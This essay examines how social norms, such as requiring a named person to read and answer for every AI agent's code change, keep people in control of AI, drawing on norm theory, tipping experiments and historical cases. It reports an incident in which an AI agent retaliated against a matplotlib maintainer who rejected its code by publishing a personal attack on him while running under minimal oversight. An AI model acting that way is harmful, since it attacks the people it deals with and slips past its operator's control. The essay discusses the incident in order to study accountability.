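# Cultural Norms That Keep People in Charge of AI, and Accountable for It

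## What it means for a culture to keep people in charge of AI

Companies, public offices and private citizens hand a growing share of their tasks and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Law, system design and culture all limit how far they may go. The cultural limits come from what people expect of one another when they use AI, what they disapprove of, and who they think must answer when something goes wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposed cultural norms as one of several ways to stop people from slowly losing their influence over society to machines. The proposal is one line long and leaves open what such a norm would look like in practice, who would follow it and why.

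In one small example, programmers on a software team use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. An agent finds a bug, writes a fix, tests it and submits the change to the shared code. The team's one rule about this is that a named person reads every change an agent makes and is accountable for it.

Several real projects have a rule like this. LLVM is a set of tools for building compilers, and its *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any AI they like, but they must read everything it writes before they ask anyone else to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is "fully accountable" for the work and should be able to answer questions about it. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* matches this almost word for word, and NumPy's *AI Policy* forbids agents to submit code on their own. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system,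 *AI Coding Assistants* allows only humans to add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs, and whoever signs takes full responsibility for the contribution.

Teams that require people to read code look the same from outside, whatever their reasons for the rule. Those reasons determine what a team does once reading becomes a nuisance.

Some programmers read code out of habit. They did so before there were AI agents and would continue if all their colleagues stopped. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of brushing her teeth, which she does whether or not she expects others to. An attitude is a view about what people should do, and it may have no effect on conduct. Bicchieri describes a culture where bribery is common and tolerated even though many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials. A programmer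 can likewise think unread code is a disgrace and still approve changes without reading them.

The rule is a social norm when programmers follow it because they believe the other programmers follow it and expect them to do the same. Anyone who breaks it risks a sanction, meaning any penalty for breaking a norm. In a team, the sanction is usually a sharp comment or a reputation for carelessness.

A norm would become a professional standard in software engineering if the occupation set it for its members and could enforce it against them, as a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. LLVM's policy partly meets this standard. It binds only one project, but it is written down, and maintainers can label a bad contribution "extractive" and eventually have moderators lock the conversation. A law comes from the state and binds people whether or not they belong to a profession or project. *Reduced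 AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such law, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while the systems are in use.

A rule can change from one of these forms to another. LLVM always had nuisance contributions and "made do without a formal policy", according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. After AI tools multiplied these contributions during 2025, the project wrote down its expectations.

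### When a rule is a social norm

Bicchieri's definition is more exact than everyday usage, and the first chapter of the book, *The Rules We Live By*, sets it out formally. Let R be a rule for situations of type S, and P a population. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions. These people know that R exists and applies to S. They also prefer to follow R in S, but only if they hold two beliefs:

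- an empirical expectation, that enough people in P do follow R;
- a normative expectation, that enough people in P think they ought to follow R, and may be ready to sanction them if they do not.

Some people need the threat of a sanction before they conform. For others it is enough that colleagues have a legitimate expectation of them.

The word "prefer" is important here, and Bicchieri explains it with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. In our case, cooperating means reading agents' changes. Someone who cares only about these payoffs skips the reading whatever the colleague does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower most prefers that both read, then that neither does, then being the only one who skips, and last being the only one who reads. The right choice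 for a norm follower therefore depends on what the colleague will do, which is why expectations matter so much.

A social norm can therefore exist without anyone following it. If every programmer on the team would read the code as long as the others did, but each wrongly believes the others have stopped, the norm still exists even though no one reads the code.

A written rule can also exist without the beliefs that would make it a norm. The Linux kernel's developers asked contributors to mark AI-assisted code with an "Assisted-by" tag, a requirement that shipped with Linux 7.0 (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*). In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping it. His first reason, "It's not universally followed", describes a missing empirical expectation. He also objected that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Laurent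 Pinchart (2026), replying on the kernel's mailing list, pointed out that a separate kernel document still asks contributors to disclose such tools. A contributor who read both messages would know what the documents require but still have little reason to think that colleagues comply.

### Agency and accountability

Norms about AI can protect two different things, human agency and accountability. Human agency is people's ability to make, influence and reverse the decisions that shape their lives. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and can face consequences for it.

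Agency is close to human autonomy, which Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) describe in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* as the capacity to form one's own values, weigh reasons and act on them. They distinguish it from "functional autonomy", the ability to run without outside control, which even a robot vacuum cleaner has. People who complain that an AI system is too autonomous mean functional autonomy.

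Agency can exist without accountability. In February 2026 an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had a rule much like the software team's. *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (Daring Fireball, 2026) quotes Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, who described the rule as "requiring a human in the loop for any new code", and that person must be able to show they understand the change. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent then wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally.

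The person running the agent had chosen its job, could message it at any time and could switch it off. In a later statement, this operator described "five to ten word replies with min supervision" and instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh reproduced the statement in a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database holds as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator came forward only anonymously, so nobody could demand a fuller explanation or impose any consequences.

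In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh contrasted this with another mishap in the same affair, when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up. Ars admitted the mistake, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the more than 1,300 people who commented knew whom to be unhappy with.

An example adapted from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) illustrates accountability without agency. The lifts in an office tower run on software that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. Suppose, as Matthias does not, that the owners have a rule that the building manager answers for the lifts. The manager has to write the explanation and may lose a bonus, but could not have foreseen what the software would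 do. No one could have stepped in either, because, as Matthias notes, no human can control sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time.

The software team's rule requires both control and accountability. Whoever reads a change has the chance to stop it, and everyone else knows whom to question because a name is attached to it.

### Four levels of control

How much agency people keep depends on how they share decisions with the machine. Baumann and colleagues distinguish four levels, each with a counterpart in the software team.

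| Level of control | In the software team |
|---|---|
| A human decides alone | A programmer writes and accepts the change without AI |
| A human decides with AI advice | The agent proposes a change; a programmer reads it and accepts or rejects it |
| AI decides and a human may intervene | The agent adds the change to the shared code; a programmer watches and can undo it |
| AI decides alone | The agent adds the change and nobody is in a position to stop it |

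Engineers call the second arrangement "human in the loop" and the third "human on the loop". Both involve human oversight, which means that a person reviews an AI system's work and has the power to change or stop it.

Such scales are much older than today's agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. A newer scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything the agent does. An approver is involved only when the agent fails, meets a serious risk or needs permission, and an observer can only watch and press an emergency switch.

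The software team ranks differently on the two scales. On the four-level scale it sits near the human end, because a person decides whether each change goes in. On Feng and colleagues' scale that person may be no more than an approver, one step from full autonomy, because the agent chose the bug, the method and the tests before anyone looked. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems at that level. The four-level scale describes a single decision, but a piece of work contains many, so a norm that "a human decides" means little until people settle which decision they mean.

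The formal level can also differ from the practical one. MJ Rathbun's operator could intervene at any moment, which is the third level. But the operator also told the agent not to ask, which brought the arrangement close to the fourth level in practice.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias's lift example is part of a larger argument, which starts from the old principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. This makes responsibility clear for ordinary machines, because the maker specifies how the machine behaves and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. Someone who burns down the house with a candle in normal use is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

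A machine that learns upsets the usual division of responsibility between maker and operator. It changes its own rules while in use, so the maker can no longer predict what it will do and the operator has no reliable manual. When it does harm, nobody may have had enough control to be fairly held responsible. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or it would have to face the gap.

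The software team can have real control over its code by reading each change, at least while changes arrive slowly enough to read. In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the idea of putting a human expert behind every machine. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". That dismissal seems too quick for the software team, because reading a change often takes less time than writing it. The change is also a fixed piece of text by the time anyone reads it, whereas the lift goes on learning after installation.

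Responsibility is harder to assign when agents act in the world. MJ Rathbun's character came from a plain-text "soul" document that the agent could edit, and its operator claimed not to know when lines such as "Don't stand down" appeared in it. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. But even if the agent wrote the attack on its own, someone started it and left it running. Matthias similarly allows that a lift's manufacturer may still be at fault for selling it without proper warnings. The responsibility gap is wide for the particular act but much narrower for the decision to run the machine.

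Norms look attractive here because a group can settle who will answer for a harm before it happens. If control no longer identifies who is responsible afterwards, the group can name someone in advance and insist that this person take enough control to make the arrangement fair. The kernel's sign-off names the person. LLVM's requirement to read the code and answer questions about it supplies some of the control, and without it a sign-off would put the programmer in the building manager's position. Matthias wanted society to address the gap "in moral practice and legislation", so custom was part of the answer from the start. Nearly twenty years later, The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that nobody can close the gap without confronting the big technology firms and people wealthy enough to ignore any rule they like.

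### The proposal and the danger behind it

Kulveit and colleagues became interested in norms because of a much larger worry than unread code. They fear gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. They argue that these systems now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot function without human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and the thought, people lose influence in both ways, and the systems can drift away from what people want. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company turns its profits into political influence and the influence into more profit. This can happen without any AI rebelling, because it only requires firms and governments to follow their own incentives. People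 would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly to the point where they could not keep themselves alive.

Section 6.3 of the paper lists three measures against excessive AI influence. Regulation would mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in some fields, and restrict its asset ownership and market participation. Progressive taxes on revenue from AI would redistribute money to people and subsidise their participation in key sectors. The third measure is to promote cultural norms that favour human agency and influence and oppose AI that is "overly autonomous or insufficiently accountable". Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

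An AI system is "overly autonomous" when it has too much control and decides something that a person should. "Insufficiently accountable" is harder to interpret, because an AI system cannot feel the loss of a licence or a good name. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's view, AI systems have no duties, but there are norms about how they ought to be, and the people who design and use them have the matching duties. On this reading, an AI system is unaccountable when no person properly answers for its actions, and the disapproval belongs with whoever left things that way.

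LLVM's rule keeps people both in charge of AI and accountable for it. The people whose time the agents were wasting wrote it themselves, without needing a legislature or a tax office. But a rule of this kind only influences people who want something from the group, such as a good reputation or getting their code accepted. MJ Rathbun's operator had no reputation at stake, and matplotlib's maintainers could do little more than close the request.

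## How a social norm holds, spreads and collapses

MJ Rathbun's operator could ignore matplotlib's disapproval without consequence, but a programmer on the software team can't, because the people who disapprove are colleagues whose help the programmer will need next week. Whether the team's rule survives depends on how much that disapproval hurts, how likely it is, and how much work it takes to follow the rule. A small model combines these three factors.

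### The tipping share

Suppose that skipping a review saves a programmer effort worth c. Someone notices the skipped review with probability v. If the whole team follows the rule, disapproval costs the culprit s. If only a share x of the team follows it, disapproval is milder, since people who skip reviews themselves have little standing to complain, and the cost is s·x. A programmer who skips can then expect to lose v·s·x, so reading is the better choice when

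v·s·x > c

The two sides are equal at the tipping share, which is the share of the group that must follow the norm before following it becomes the better choice for the rest:

x* = c / (v·s)

When the share of readers is above x*, programmers do better by reading, so the share climbs until everyone reads. Below x*, they do better by skipping, and each programmer who stops reading makes disapproval milder for the next one, until no one reads. The same twenty people can end up in either state, depending on how many of them read at the start.

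With s fixed at 10, four cases show how much the tipping share can move.

| Situation | c | v | x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewing | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Agents write more, so there is more to read | 5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Skipped reviews are harder to notice | 3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Reviewing becomes easier | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

In the ordinary case, nine members of a team of twenty can lapse and reading is still worthwhile for the others. When c rises to 5, the fourth lapse starts the collapse. When the tipping share is 1.2, the norm cannot hold, because it would need more readers than the team has. Even if everyone else reads, a programmer who skips saves 3 and expects to lose only 2.5.

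AI agents are likely to worsen both c and v. They produce more code to read, which raises c, and one unread approval is harder to spot among hundreds, which lowers v. Pressure from faster rivals would raise c further. A team can offset this by raising v. If c is 5 but the team discovers every skipped review, x* returns to 0.5. LLVM's requirement that contributors be able to answer questions about their code probably raises v, since someone who has not read a change will struggle to explain it.

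The last row of the table shows how a norm can start from nothing. Suppose nobody reads agents' changes, and a few programmers then decide to read every one, whatever their colleagues do. Once this committed minority exceeds 25% of the team, the others do better by joining in. On a team of twenty, that takes six people, whereas it would take eleven if c were still 3.

These figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out a good deal, including conscience. If a programmer would feel bad about approving unread code, and that feeling counts as 1 on the same scale, the ordinary tipping share drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The model also omits the awkwardness of telling a colleague off, which may keep people quiet even when they notice a violation.

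In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which people join in once enough of their peers have, with "enough" differing from person to person. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) counts this model among the foundations of research on tipping. Imagine ten programmers deciding whether to read AI-written code. The first will read it even if nobody else does, the second will read it if one other person does, the third needs two others, and so on up to nine. The first starts, the second follows, and soon all ten are reading. If the second programmer needs two others instead of one, only the first reads. The two teams are almost identical, so a survey of average attitudes would give little sign that only one of them has the norm.

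### How large a minority has to be

A committed minority can overturn a whole group's convention, as Centola, Becker and colleagues showed in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. Both players gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's answer, yet every group soon settled on one name. Then the researchers' confederates, whom the other players could not identify, all began typing a different name and stuck to it until the end.

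Confederates who made up 21% of the group or less failed, and by the last round an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name. Where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The jump fitted a simulation in which players use whichever name they have met most often in their last twelve encounters. The threshold in that simulation is about 24%, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. It rose to 40% when players remembered a hundred encounters, and fell below 10% when they liked the new name twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as universal. The match between 25% and the last row of the table above does not confirm the model either, since the values of c and v there are arbitrary.

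A naming game is weak evidence about a norm like code review. Every name is equally easy to type, so once a group has settled on one, nobody gains by using another, whereas a programmer gains by skipping a review even if everyone else does theirs. In *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) explain that empirical expectations can be enough to sustain a convention, but a rule that goes against self-interest also needs normative expectations.

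The game also fined every mismatch automatically, whereas on the team someone has to notice the unread change and speak up. The confederates were acting on instructions, while real first movers have to spend hours reading that their colleagues can spend on something else. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) likewise argues that fashions and greetings spread easily because complying requires little sacrifice, while norms of protest or generosity spread more slowly. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* also lists high adoption costs and widespread self-interest among the conditions that work against tipping.

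Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, came closer to the team's situation by penalising people who broke with the group. They put 1,020 students into 54 small societies, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, so every society settled on it. Then the rewards changed for one person after another, until everyone would have earned more from green. Anyone whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty. It grew with the number of people in the society choosing that other colour, so the first to abandon blue paid the most.

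In this experiment, the tipping threshold is the share of people who must leave the old norm before leaving becomes the better choice for the rest. A high threshold therefore protects the norm. The formula is

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5·b/p

where b is the extra reward from one's preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty. As in the team's model, what matters is the gain from breaking the norm relative to the penalty. The 0.5 appears because the students penalised whoever was in the minority, on either side, while the team penalises only people who skip.

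None of the six societies changed when the threshold was 43%. All six changed when the researchers brought it down to 30% by raising the reward for green, and five of six changed when they brought it down to 23% by lowering the penalty. Their model had put the dividing line between change and no change at about 35%, and it correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies.

In another condition, the students set the penalty themselves. They set it high, and five of six societies stayed with blue although nearly everyone would have gained from green. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap, because the old norm had become harmful. The result is more encouraging for people who want to preserve a norm under pressure, because strong enough disapproval can sustain a practice after most people's private reasons for it have gone. But there is little warning before such a norm fails,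 since the societies that did reach their threshold changed rapidly.

Estimates of how large a minority must be to tip a social norm vary widely. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (2025) and found an average threshold of 24% in models and 27% in empirical work, with tipping possible from 10% to 43%. Their analysis covers cases in which a minority grew into a majority, so the averages give little idea of how often minorities fail. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes models in which the threshold ranges from 10% to 40% depending on how committed the minority is, and mentions observed cases in which a few dozen people set off abrupt change.

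Group loyalty can stop the process even when the minority is very large. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) describes a coordination game run around the 2020 US election with groups of all strong Republicans or all strong Democrats. After each group had settled on a choice, the researchers paid half its members to switch. Their own account, *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, covers 68 groups. When the options had the neutral labels @ and #, many of the unpaid members followed. When the labels were pictures of Trump and Biden in winning and losing poses, the researchers found no significant effect on the unpaid members. If reading agents' code came to signal being for or against AI, a committed minority might have just as much trouble winning over the other camp.

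### When people misjudge one another

A programmer deciding whether to read a change has to guess x. Suppose 16 of the 20 programmers read, but each believes that only 8 do. In the ordinary case, each expects to lose 2.4 and save 3 by skipping, so they all stop reading. If they knew the true number, they would expect to lose 4.8 by skipping and would keep reading.

In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject something but go along with it because they believe most others accept it. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024) distinguishes this from preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their own views to fit in or avoid criticism. Each can reinforce the other. If every programmer dislikes code nobody has read but says nothing for fear of seeming slow, each may take the others' silence for approval.

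In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested what happens when people learn what others really think. They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

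Half of the men, chosen at random, learned the true figure for their session. All the men then chose between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who weren't told the figure, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were told, and the men who had underestimated the others' support accounted for the increase. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 6% of the men who weren't told said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16% of those who were. For job interviews, the shares were 1% and about 6%. The study was too small to establish whether more of the wives had found work.

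The men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a separate national survey, using a method that hides each person's answer, and support was still 80%. Misperceptions were small among men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and large among those who rarely did. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of students at King Saud University that largely reproduced the underestimate. The survey's questions about how women's work affects the family produced markedly different patterns, so a misperception about one question may not extend to related ones.

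Public information also helped in the colour experiment. With the threshold at 43%, at which no society had changed without help, a poll of preferences led to change in five of six societies, and information about what people typically preferred at each stage led to change in four of six. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' later summary, gives the combined total as ten of twelve, not nine. The students already knew how preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked by assuring each of them that the others were ready to change. Faster feedback about what people were choosing led to change in only one of six societies. Fewer people tried to start a change, apparently because they could quickly see that most others were sticking with blue.

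A team that wants to protect its review rule should therefore be careful about what it publishes. An anonymous poll showing that most programmers want people to read agents' changes could strengthen the norm, while a log showing that half of them approve changes without reading them could end it, even if both figures are true. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, warn more generally that attempts to change behaviour through social information can easily fail or backfire unless people design them carefully.

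### Whether norms erode faster than they form

Bad examples seem to influence strangers more than good ones do. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, had 842 students each choose a charity. In each of 20 periods, the student and the charity started with 100 tokens each, and the student could give tokens to the charity, take tokens from it or do neither. Separate surveys confirmed that people regard taking as inappropriate. Even so, between 42% and 45% of the students took tokens in the first period.

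After that period, the researchers placed the students in groups of two or four. Some students learned nothing about the others' choices, and the amounts they gave or took barely changed. Others could see what their group members had done, and the charities' balances fell by an average of 21.9 tokens relative to the first period. For every token the others took on average, a student gave about 0.24 tokens less in the next period, but seeing others give had no detectable effect.

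A third set of students also saw whether their group members had correctly answered a quiz question about Philadelphia's baseball team. With this trivial sign of having something in common, each token that others gave now raised giving by 0.20, while each token that others took still reduced it, by 0.12. The charities' balances fell by only 7.5 tokens, not significantly different from the result among students who saw nothing.

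The experiment supports only part of the claim that norms erode faster than they form. It measured compliance with a norm that people already recognised, not how long a new one takes to form. Nobody could punish anyone, and one student's choices had no effect on another's earnings. Bicchieri and colleagues also acknowledge that they would need another test, displaying random quiz results, to be certain that the shared trait made the difference. Still, the lopsided response among strangers matters for a norm with a tipping share, because a few visible lapses can push a group below x* and an equal number of good examples may not bring it back.

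Open-source projects may be especially exposed, because many contributors know each other only by username. When Jeff Layton told the kernel's developers that contributors did not universally use the "Assisted-by" tag, everyone on the mailing list learned of the lapses at once. Violations can also spread from one norm to another. In laboratory experiments reported in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, people who saw someone break one norm went on to break others, especially similar ones. In a field experiment, workers who read about celebrities evading taxes stole more at work. On the software team, tolerating unread code might likewise weaken the habit of testing it.

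*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports that stronger norms were more resistant to change. For 28 days, participants made decisions about contributing to a group and were asked each day what they expected others to do and approve of. Andrighetto and Vriens measure a norm's strength by how closely people's expectations agree and how accurately those expectations predict what others do and believe. Programmers who have reviewed each other's work for years may well have shared, accurate expectations about human code, but they have had far less time to form them about code written by agents.

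## What happened to norms around earlier technologies

Norms around cars, cigarettes and nuclear weapons have had far longer to develop than programmers' expectations of one another when AI agents write code, which are only a few years old. Some of those older norms held, some needed constant support, and an industry reversed one of them.

### Drink-driving

Drunk driving was illegal in the United States long before most Americans treated it as shameful. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, and from 1984 Congress pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21. But deaths stopped falling after 1985.

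In late 1988 Jay Winsten of Harvard's school of public health began a campaign for the "designated driver", the one person in a group who stays sober and drives the others home. According to Harvard Gazette's *Life of the Party* (2010), Winsten got the idea into the scripts of more than 160 television episodes, including *Cheers* and *The Cosby Show*, and bars offered the driver free soft drinks. The idea made the norm against drunk driving much easier to follow (a lower c in the tipping-share model), since everyone else in the group could still drink.

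Alcohol-related road deaths fell by a quarter in the four years after the designated-driver campaign began, from 23,626 a year. Winsten credits several causes. Police, legislators and MADD were also working against drunk driving in those years, and because television reached the whole country, there was no unexposed group for comparison. A Harvard Business School case study, excerpted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, cites a marked drop in drinking drivers on the road and national surveys in which many more people reported using designated drivers. This is reasonable evidence that the campaign contributed, but it comes from the university that ran the campaign, and some people may have reported using designated drivers because they had learned that this answer sounded respectable.

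The norm against drunk driving has not replaced enforcement, and police still step up their patrols every August. *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, counts 11,904 deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2024, or 30% of all road deaths. This count is not directly comparable to the 1988 figure, which is about twice as high, because it covers only crashes involving a driver over the legal limit, while the older figure included crashes involving any alcohol. MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024* reports that these deaths have risen 17% since 2019.

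### Indoor smoking

Before smoking bans, people could smoke in bars without asking permission, and anyone who disliked the smoke had to put up with it or leave. Health campaigners wanted to protect staff as well as customers, while many bar owners feared losing business. The bans took effect when much of the public did not yet support them.

France extended its indoor smoking ban to bars in 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports surveys taken once before the ban and twice afterwards. Support for smoke-free bars among smokers rose from 29% before the ban to 61% in the first survey after it and 77% in the second, about five years on. Support among non-smokers rose from 62% to 82% and then 88%, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

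*Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* reports that before Scotland's smoking ban, 59% of bar workers who smoked expected it to hurt business. Afterwards, 22% thought it had. Their views on fairness changed less. The share who called the ban an unfair restriction on smokers fell from 44% to 36%, a change small enough to be chance, and non-smokers' views on fairness did not change. Much of the resistance seems to have rested on a mistaken forecast, which living under the ban corrected.

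Both studies compare a country with itself over time, so they cannot rule out that support would have grown anyway. But a slow trend is unlikely to explain a 32-point jump in support among French smokers between two surveys. It also helped that smokers could step outside and that everyone in the room could see and smell a violation.

### Jaywalking

In American cities around 1910, children played in the street and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. Most people thought a driver who went faster than a horse was to blame for any harm that followed. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs reversed this norm by 1930.

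Norton said in an interview for 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that 17,000 to 18,000 people died in traffic in 1923, three-quarters of them pedestrians. That year 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions to require a device on every car that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The auto industry paid for a "vote no" campaign, and voters rejected the measure seven to one. In Norton's account, the industry learned from the scare that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

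Rules alone had not kept pedestrians out of the road. They ignored painted crosswalks, an Illinois judge struck down one city's crossing rules, and women in Kansas City used their parasols against policemen who tried to keep them out of the road. Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jay walker" was someone too backward to walk properly in a city. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards in 1921 telling people that they were jaywalking, and at a New York safety parade a clown let a slow Model T bump him from behind repeatedly.

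Los Angeles combined ridicule with law. A commission dominated by motoring interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every radio station explained the rules nightly for a week. Then the police mostly blew whistles at jaywalkers instead of fining them, so that a crowd would watch them walk back to the kerb. The police began serious enforcement only after months of warnings. The code became a model for other cities.

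The carmakers' trade association also supplied newspapers with blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent back statistics about who was at fault. George Graham, who ran the scheme, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents before the first forms came in. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had remarked that it had become the fashion to blame jaywalking for 70% to 90% of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles using the word in all years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

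Norton has unusually good evidence of what the industry intended, because its leaders explained their plans to one another in speeches and trade journals. It is harder to say how much they achieved, because cars were filling the streets anyway and pedestrians gave way to them out of fear. Most people went on crossing wherever they thought it safe, so blame shifted more than behaviour did. Some pedestrians tried to answer with the term "jay driver", but nobody with as much money as the industry promoted it.

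This is perhaps the most uncomfortable of the six cases for AI. The industry's slogan was, in effect, "People must take responsibility", and it shifted responsibility from the people who brought a dangerous machine into the street to the people it hit. A norm that users answer for whatever an AI system does could benefit the system's makers in the same way.

### Camera glasses

In 2013 Google began selling Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, to selected buyers for $1,500. Some bars and cinemas banned it, people nicknamed its wearers "Glassholes", and Google stopped selling it to the public in January 2015. Glass was also expensive, odd to look at and not very useful, so it might have failed even if nobody had minded the camera, though people often credit its failure to the norm against filming strangers without their knowledge.

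Later smart glasses make the victory look smaller. *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026), a warning from the digital-rights group EFF, describes a decade of mostly failed smart glasses, followed by a year in which the models from Meta, Facebook's parent company, outgrew their "curious niche". *Meta glasses face more challenges* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that sales were strong by August 2026, but that misuse had led to bans and to apps that warn people when a device with a camera is nearby.

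The norm still exists. In July, *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) reported that online criticism was affecting whether owners wore their glasses. In September, Meta released glasses that play sound but cannot take photos or record video. *Will Ray-Ban Meta's new audio-only glasses be enough to ease privacy concerns?* (Atallah, 2026) discussed them in the context of growing scrutiny of glasses with cameras. The Dutch optician Hans Anders then stopped selling Meta's glasses (Reuters, *Hans Anders halts Meta smart glasses sales over privacy concerns*, 2026). It has more than 400 stores and was the first retailer to do so, according to TechRadar's *Dutch eyewear giant becomes first retailer to halt Meta Ray-ban sales*. European regulators are also considering restrictions.

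Meta's glasses can sell well and still meet strong disapproval, because most of the people who buy them are not the people who object to them. Bystanders are also less likely to notice a violation, since Meta's glasses look much like ordinary Ray-Bans, whereas anyone could spot Glass from across a room. The detection apps are meant to help bystanders notice. The two products differ in price, appearance and usefulness, so comparing them cannot show how much the norm itself weakened.

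### Heritable genome editing

Most scientific bodies oppose starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, because the child would pass the changes on to later generations. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes the organisers of a 2023 international summit, who judged that there was not yet enough evidence of safety or enough public debate. One obstacle is that editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells.

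The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm in 2018 by announcing the birth of twins from embryos edited to resist HIV. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, a court revealed a third child, and the scientist spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, then about $430,000. The penalties were severe but came too late to prevent the births.

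In the United States, Congress has for about a decade attached a rider to each year's spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving gene-edited embryos. This in effect makes pregnancies with such embryos illegal. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line". However, Congress must renew it every year, and it binds nobody abroad. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the main editing tools, also forbids licensees to use them on the human germline.

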